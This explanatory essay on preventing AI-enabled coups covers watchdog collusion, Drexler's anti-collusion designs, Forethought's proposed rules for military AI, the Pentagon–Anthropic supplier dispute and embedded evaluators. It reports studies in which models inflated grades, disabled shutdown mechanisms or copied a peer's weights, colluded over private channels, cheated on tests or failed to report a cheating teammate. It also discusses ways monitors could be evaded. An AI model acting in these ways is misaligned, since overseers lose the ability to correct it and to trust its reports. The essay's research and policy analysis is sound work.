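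Even independent evaluators might give in to threats. Clymer and colleagues asked thirty people what they would do if a misbehaving AI system threatened to make them suffer later. About 17 percent said they would not report it. The survey was small and informal, so it proves little, but it suggests that human evaluators also need protection.

### If the watchdogs join the workers

AI monitors and the systems they watch might gain more by cooperating with each other than by doing their jobs. Clymer and colleagues suggest training them to have unrelated goals, and arranging the work so that many systems would have to cooperate to cause a catastrophe.

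Shared disloyalty would limit what extra watchdogs could achieve. If each watchdog has a 30 percent chance of detecting and proving a plot, thirteen working independently have a 99 percent chance between them. But if there is a 10 percent chance that a shared flaw keeps them all silent, the chance of detection cannot exceed 90 percent, however many watchdogs there are. With *D* at 0.9 and *C* at 0, the risk of detection deters a system only if it values success at less than 9.

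Plotters can also offer watchdogs more than humans do, as coup leaders do when they promise posts and pardons. Clymer and colleagues discuss a possible defence against such offers to AI advisers, which could also apply to watchdogs. People would keep an adviser's weights and memory, and reward it later if it turned out to have told the truth. If humans were about to lose power, they would destroy the weights and memory so that the new rulers could not reward the adviser for its silence. This works only if the adviser cares about rewards that far ahead.

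Clymer and colleagues rate coup-proofing as strong on practicality, because developers could try it without major research advances. They rate its maximum strength as only moderate, since it depends on assumptions about the systems' goals. They rate its scalability, meaning how well the argument would hold for much more powerful AI, as moderate too, because strongly superhuman systems might evade the incentives entirely. So the scheme could be one layer of protection now, but it is a weak basis for giving AI systems control of an army.

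### Drexler's case that collusion is avoidable

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that researchers had neglected arrangements of several AI systems because they assumed that highly capable systems would always collude. In his view, whether systems collude depends on conditions that designers can control. Collusion becomes much harder when the systems are many and varied, when it would fail unless all of them took part, when they can exchange little information, and when each makes a single decision, without repeated dealings with the others or much knowledge of them.

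Drexler thinks designers already have ordinary reasons to prefer the safer conditions. To get a reliable answer, they can ask several systems for proposals and have different systems criticise the proposals. Any one critic could expose a deception. Systems with separate tasks also have less reason to know what the others are doing.

Drexler's argument is about systems that answer questions. A government's systems would meet fewer of these conditions because they would work on long tasks, keep records and share networks. A few colluding systems might also be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing to stop them. Requiring several different systems to approve a dangerous step would bring a government closer to what Drexler describes.

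Critics replied that systems much smarter than people would see that they could all do better by cooperating. Each could cooperate if it expected enough of the others to do so, without needing a message or signal, whereas Singh's army officers need a broadcast. Copies of a model would find this easiest, and one critic noted that nobody knows how to train a copy to treat another copy as a stranger.

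Drexler replied that he claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, so one that fails does not refute him. He would treat the agreement of several copies as a single opinion and give the critic's job to a different system. Designers could also deny the copies the shared clock they would need to act at the same moment, and any new information they would need for a joint plan. Or designers could rerun a saved copy many times to see how it behaves in other circumstances.

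This is a good answer to the claim that collusion is inevitable. But it shows only that some arrangement would work, and a government has to decide whether the one it can build is likely to work. Drexler's conditions are most convincing for systems that people can still test and confine. Restricting a system's messages gives less protection if the system can work out what the others will do from very little information.

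Another critic objected that systems built to catch each other lying have to reason about deception and other minds. He thought it safer to build a system for one narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if the system starts reasoning about minds at all. A system that monitors others for deception would always set off that alarm.

### Collusion in experiments

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on tasks that groups of agents were supposed to solve together, such as dividing up software work. Two agents in each group had a private channel but were not told to collude. With 11 of the models, the pair gained an advantage over the rest of the group, compared with groups that had no private channel. An AI judge that read the messages saw a clear rise in collusion for only two models.

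The first result is weak evidence that the channel helped. If the channel had made no difference, about half the models would have shown some gain by chance, and 11 or more would have done so about a third of the time. When the experimenters told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, 15 models showed an advantage, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

A watchdog that only reads messages could miss collusion or report collusion that never happened. Some pairs gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious, while others planned to collude and then did not. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims each reduced collusion significantly. But their measurements relied on knowing which agents formed the pair, and a real watchdog would have to find that out.

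### Shielding another system

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if done faithfully. In some scenarios, the model had to grade a second model that deserved to fail. Nobody asked the models to protect the other model, but all eight tested sometimes did so, at rates of up to 99 percent. They inflated grades, disabled the shutdown or copied the other model's weights to another server. They did this more often for models they had worked well with before, but sometimes also for uncooperative ones.

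Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and argue that the shutdown was wrong. An open refusal is a better failure for a watchdog than a hidden one, because the evaluators at least learn that there is a problem.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, mostly found the same pattern. The size of the effect was less consistent, and the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from those in the original study by more than 20 percentage points. In another test, the replication replaced the second model with a human employee who would lose his job. Across the four models in this test, protection of humans and of AI systems did not differ significantly.

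This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems, but it doesn't make the models better watchdogs. A model that is reluctant to get anyone dismissed might protect a disloyal colonel as readily as a disloyal model. A government could avoid telling watchdogs what happens to those they accuse, but the workers have to know about the punishment for it to deter them.

### Reporting a colleague who cheats

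*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested reporting more directly. The researchers placed 1,260 agents, running on seven models, in 420 teams and gave each agent a programming task that it could not complete honestly, because one of the tests contradicted the instructions. Each team also had a scripted member. In a third of the teams, this member announced in the team chat that it had cheated to pass its own test. The researchers told half the teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat.

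Among agents in teams with a cheat, 31 percent of those who knew about the auditor mentioned the cheating in their final report, compared with 29 percent of those who didn't know. That difference could easily be due to chance. The choice of model mattered far more. Two Claude models reported the cheat in about 90 percent of cases, while the other five models did so in about 6 percent. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those five, never read the message because they submitted their work as soon as the tests passed.

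Nobody had asked these agents to watch each other or offered them a reward for doing so, so the experiment shows what models do by default. Cheating on a programming test is much less serious than a coup. Still, these agents did more than those in the Hugging Face attack, none of which alerted a human.

The cheat's message also made some of the agents that should have reported it more likely to cheat. Among agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, 78 percent cheated when the scripted member said nothing, 98 percent when it admitted cheating, and 45 percent when it said it had reported the problem honestly. A watchdog that reads the workers' messages to catch a plot may therefore join it. This danger also depends on the model, since neither Claude model cheated in any condition.

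Because models differ in how often they report, choosing monitors well matters more than having many of them. Five independent monitors that each report 6 percent of the time would expose a cheating model 27 percent of the time, while a single monitor with a 90 percent rate would do much better. But both models that reported reliably in Ozer and colleagues' experiment come from Anthropic. A government that chose its monitors by this test would buy them all from one company, and a flaw or secret loyalty in that company's models could stop them all from reporting.

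## Proposed rules for AI in governments and armies

The official who chooses a government's AI systems and their monitors may also be the person those systems and monitors need to restrain. A 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, proposes rules for governments and AI developers to adopt before AI systems can help much with a coup. The paper's proposals assume a democracy with AI systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Forethought's shorter 2026 list, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, focuses on what legislatures and other public bodies could do.

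Most of the rules target people who command obedient AI systems, but a few would also hinder AI systems acting for themselves.

### How South Korean officers slowed a self-coup

Late on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution lets a majority of the assembly end martial law, so Yoon had to prevent a vote. Police closed the gates, and some members climbed the fence. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of the 300 members had reached the chamber, and they voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn.

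No unit fought for the assembly, but several officers were slow to help Yoon. One who controlled the airspace over central Seoul reportedly delayed the special forces' helicopters for about forty minutes because nobody would tell him their purpose. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon phoned and told him to drag members out, and that he did not do it. Yoon denied giving the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, whose unit helped defend the capital, testified that he received a similar order from his commander and told reinforcements not to cross a bridge leading to the assembly.

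These officers had reason to stress their reluctance once Yoon had failed. But soldiers broke into the assembly building before the vote and still did not stop it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it found that the assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. Forethought thinks the commanders' refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

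Units that stand aside usually help plotters, but Yoon needed soldiers to carry legislators out of the chamber, so officers could obstruct him by doing very little. Obedient AI systems would remove that obstacle. If an order passes through five officers who each independently have an 80 percent chance of carrying it out promptly, it gets through without delay only 33 percent of the time. If instances of one model hold all five posts and make the same choice, it gets through 80 percent of the time. A model trained to put the president first would almost always comply, and it could also seal the building before most legislators arrived.

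Human reluctance is an unreliable safeguard. Yoon's troops did fly to the assembly, and a bolder commander might have cleared the chamber. An AI system that refused unlawful orders could be more reliable than these officers, because every instance might refuse at once.

### Rules for people who command obedient AI systems

Forethought's first rule is that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it. In one of its scenarios, an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which comes first when they conflict, and the robots carry out some illegal orders.

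South Korea shows why the rule is hard to write. The constitution allows a president to declare martial law in an emergency, and the court took four months to rule on Yoon's declaration, which an AI system would have had to judge that night. A narrower rule, such as never helping to stop a legislature from meeting, would have been easier to apply. Forethought's 2026 list includes a minimal version, under which government systems must not help undermine the constitutional order, though Forethought acknowledges that this too is hard to assess. Some dangerous acts, such as giving a model a secret loyalty, may be legal, so rules would have to ban them separately.

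A model could be trained to follow the law, but its developer could remove that rule by retraining it, and a government could buy a model that never had the rule. If a statute required the rule, the legislature would have to repeal the statute, or a president would have to break the law openly. The rule offers little protection against a scheming system, which would follow the law until it was ready to act.

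A second rule would limit how large an autonomous force any one person can command. The limit would have to be low, since fewer than 2,000 soldiers were enough to occupy large parts of central Tokyo in 1936. A president sits above every commander, so the limit would restrain him only if the people below him could refuse his orders. If ten commanders each controlled a tenth of the robots, he would have to persuade ten people, provided he could not quickly replace them all. To restrain AI systems as well, the rule would also have to limit how many weapons one model operates. Otherwise, the same model could run the small forces of a hundred commanders.

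Forethought would also require several senior officials to approve major orders to military AI systems, possibly with a judge able to veto the orders. The judge matters most in a self-coup, because a president can usually dismiss the officials. Human approvers could also block an AI system acting on its own behalf if they had information it could not alter. The 2026 list adds geofencing, which means building weapons that do not work in certain places, such as the capital.

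In the United States, these limits would be easy to remove if they existed only as military policy. Forethought notes that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time. Congress could put limits into the annual defence bill, which it has to pass each year. The 2026 list also proposes that agencies log their use of AI as federal records and that software automatically report suspicious behaviour to a court or congressional committee. That would give people outside the president's chain of command a chance to learn of an attempt to seize control in time.

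A further rule would prevent a few people from keeping the most powerful AI capabilities to themselves. Forethought wants companies to share strategic planning abilities widely, so that a president's opponents have advice as good as his. Hacking abilities should go first to those who defend important systems. Several government bodies should oversee military abilities, which are too dangerous to share widely. This sharing could end if a company withheld a model or a government classified it. Sharing also gives thieves and escaping AI systems more places to attack, so it is mainly a defence against human plotters.

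### Rules that would also hinder AI systems

Forethought recommends that armies use AI systems from several independent projects to design and develop military AI, which goes further than the common recommendation to buy it from several suppliers. Otherwise, one company's models might design every drone, whoever built it, and leave the same weakness in all of them. The rule would help against a plotter to whom one company's models were secretly loyal, and against a scheming model that tried to put its own backdoor into weapons. A procurement office that accepted the best bid each time could drop the rule without announcing it.

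Forethought proposes that AI companies have different teams control different stages of a model's development, even once AI systems can do all the work. A chief executive who wanted to plant a loyalty in a model would then need help from more than one team. So would a model trying to pass its aims to its successor, provided the teams did not all rely on that model. The company could also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and store it in several places. A later check would reveal tampering, but not a loyalty that predates the fingerprint.

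The chief executive could undo the separation between teams unless a law or a government contract required it. Forethought favours contracts because they are easier to obtain than laws and can give both sides a veto over dangerous projects.

### Which models the US military uses

The US military has moved from one main AI supplier to several, though for reasons other than coup-proofing. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work. ChatGPT and Grok joined it on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). For classified networks, the department announced agreements on May 1 with Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026). These seven agreements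 may not provide seven independent models, because a cloud company can run another developer's model.

Anthropic had been the Pentagon's main supplier of AI models for classified work. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that about 90 percent of that work had moved to other models, including all the work on Maven, a system for analysing battlefield information. He told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake because another company's model might overtake it (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department also wants to avoid depending on any one vendor.

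Neither aim requires units that might have to resist each other to use different models. If everyone chooses the best model, most may choose the same one. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army has several AI advisers, but most officers rely on the most capable. Plotters hack that adviser and have it tell all these officers at once that the coup has already succeeded. This would work better than the broadcasts Singh describes, because each officer would hear the claim from an adviser he trusted.

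Current systems are far from replacing an army. One official told Vincent that he could not build agents on GenAI.mil or use it in his inbox. Classified uses have gone further. Forethought mentions reports that Claude helped with targeting against Iran.

### The dispute over suppliers' limits

Anthropic lost its military work because it would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. Anthropic sued in two courts.

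On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On September 25, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate supply-chain-risk designation made under another law. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to block work that the Pentagon considered authorised. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that those intentions were irrelevant.

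On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree to rehear it. *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* (MeriTalk) reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products.

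Both rulings leave suppliers free to ask for limits in a contract and the Pentagon free to refuse them. The appeals ruling also lets the department treat restrictions inside a model as a security risk. The department might make the same argument against a company that trained its models to refuse unlawful orders. The company could answer that no contract authorises a coup, but the president's lawyers would presumably describe the orders as lawful.

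The dispute also exposes a conflict between two of Forethought's ideas. Forethought argues that some safeguards will last because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. But the Pentagon didn't need to change Anthropic's terms, because other companies were willing to replace Anthropic. The more suppliers an army has, the more easily it can replace one that refuses, so limits meant to prevent a coup would be safer if they were set by a law that binds every supplier.

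Some limits have survived in contracts. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that one company's agreement requires respect for constitutional rights and human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. But suppliers may be unable to tell whether an army follows such terms, because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to its models on national security systems. This lack of access protects the army from sabotage by a supplier, but also keeps the supplier from noticing a coup.

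The Pentagon may also have wanted fewer refusals from the models themselves. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the document was a draft and that the signed contract omits the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation. An army has ordinary reasons to want fewer refusals, because a model that won't discuss weapons is of little use to it. But training that removes those refusals could also remove the refusal to arrest legislators, unless the developer tests for it separately.

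Anthropic still sells to other parts of the government. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports an agreement on October 27 that offers Claude at a discount to federal agencies in all three branches. If Congress and the courts used Claude while the army used rival models, the dispute would have produced the separation that Forethought recommends. But the agreement doesn't require this, and Congress and the courts can also buy the models the army uses.

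### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Six companies, including these two, also pledged in a voluntary White House accord to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They can watch models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases them, and talk to staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR began work on these terms in October and will publish its findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that the assessors have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

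Anthropic says evaluators assess, verify and report, while the company remains responsible for its models' safety. Evaluators may therefore learn of a problem early, but they can resist mainly by telling other people. How freely they can do so is disputed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, on October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose major redactions.

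Evaluators also need a reason to report bad news about a company that may be paying them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Company staff may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe they were dismissed for their contact with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

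Forethought wants auditors looking for a secret loyalty to see the training data, the code that produced it and the history of changes to that code, because planting a loyalty may require unusual techniques that leave traces there. An employee's general view of the company would not be enough. Tests of the finished model are less informative. Researchers told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often fail to predict how a system will behave outside the test. An evaluator at the company also cannot see what an army later does with its copy of the model on a classified network.

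### Whether leaders would leave the rules in place

One objection to these rules is that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup could get rid of them first. The Saudi king removed the National Guard's commander by decree in 2017, and the Pentagon replaced Anthropic within months. Forethought accepts that this could happen but expects other powerful people to defend rules that protect their own access and influence. It also argues that leaders who don't know who will be able to seize power have reason to support safeguards now.

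Forethought's better reply is that many would-be usurpers are opportunists. A president who finds that he already commands every robot in the capital might use them to seize power, even if he would never have spent two years removing the judge's veto first. Even a determined plotter would have to remove some safeguards in public, which would warn his opponents. This reply doesn't apply to rules that one official can waive in secret.

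Safeguards can also leave a country behind its rivals. Forethought worries about this, since protecting democracy achieves little if the democracy then loses a war, and it prefers rules that do not much reduce what the military can do. Iraq's experience suggests that such rules exist. The ban on joint training had done great harm, but the Republican Guard fought well in 1988 under its own command. Geofencing the capital would hardly hinder an army in a foreign war, but requiring three signatures for every drone strike could hinder it a great deal, so a government might require extra approvals only for domestic targets.

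Dividing AI forces among several commanders could also lead them to fight each other, as Sudan's army and the RSF did. The danger might be greater with AI systems, because soldiers often hesitate to shoot at their own army and AI systems might not. But most of the proposed rules do not require a second army. They give people the power to withhold approval, and a judge who can only refuse to unlock the robots cannot use them to start a civil war. The risk is greater where a government gives each commander a complete robot force near the capital, so limiting how much force each commander controls is safer if the forces also need outside approval to act there.

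### One national AI project or several

A government could put the development of its most advanced AI under a single project. Supporters hope this would end the race between companies, leave more time and money for safety, and better protect model weights from foreign spies and from AI systems trying to escape. Forethought accepts that these benefits are possible but thinks the risk of a coup is a reason against centralising.

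The main concern about having a single AI project is that nobody outside it would know enough to check its models. The project's own AI systems would have to help with the audit, and they might have the same loyalty they were supposed to detect. If there were several projects of similar ability, each could use its models to monitor the others'. A single project would also have no competitors pushing it to share its best models, and any flaw in its work would affect every ministry and weapon that used it.

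Whether a single project is safer than several competing ones depends partly on how much racing increases the danger. Suppose three competing companies each have a 10 percent chance of producing a scheming model, and a single careful project has a 4 percent chance. If one scheming model is enough for a disaster, the single project is safer, with a 4 percent risk compared with 27 percent for the three companies. If a disaster requires every advanced model to scheme, the three companies are safer, with a risk of 0.1 percent. That 0.1 percent assumes the companies' failures are independent, and common training methods could make it much higher.

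These figures leave out the people in charge. Strong security can keep spies out of a national project, but it protects much less against the project's director or the president who appointed him. Centralisation could therefore reduce the danger from AI systems acting for themselves but increase the danger of a person seizing power.

If a government does create such a project, Forethought recommends partnering with private companies rather than full nationalisation, and letting several organisations sell access to the project's models. Legislators, courts and perhaps allied governments would oversee the project, and no single official could run it alone. The 2026 list adds compulsory outside audits and sunset clauses, which end the project's powers on a fixed date unless the legislature renews them. Forethought wants someone to draft this plan now, because a government would probably set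 up the project during a crisis and use whatever plan was ready.
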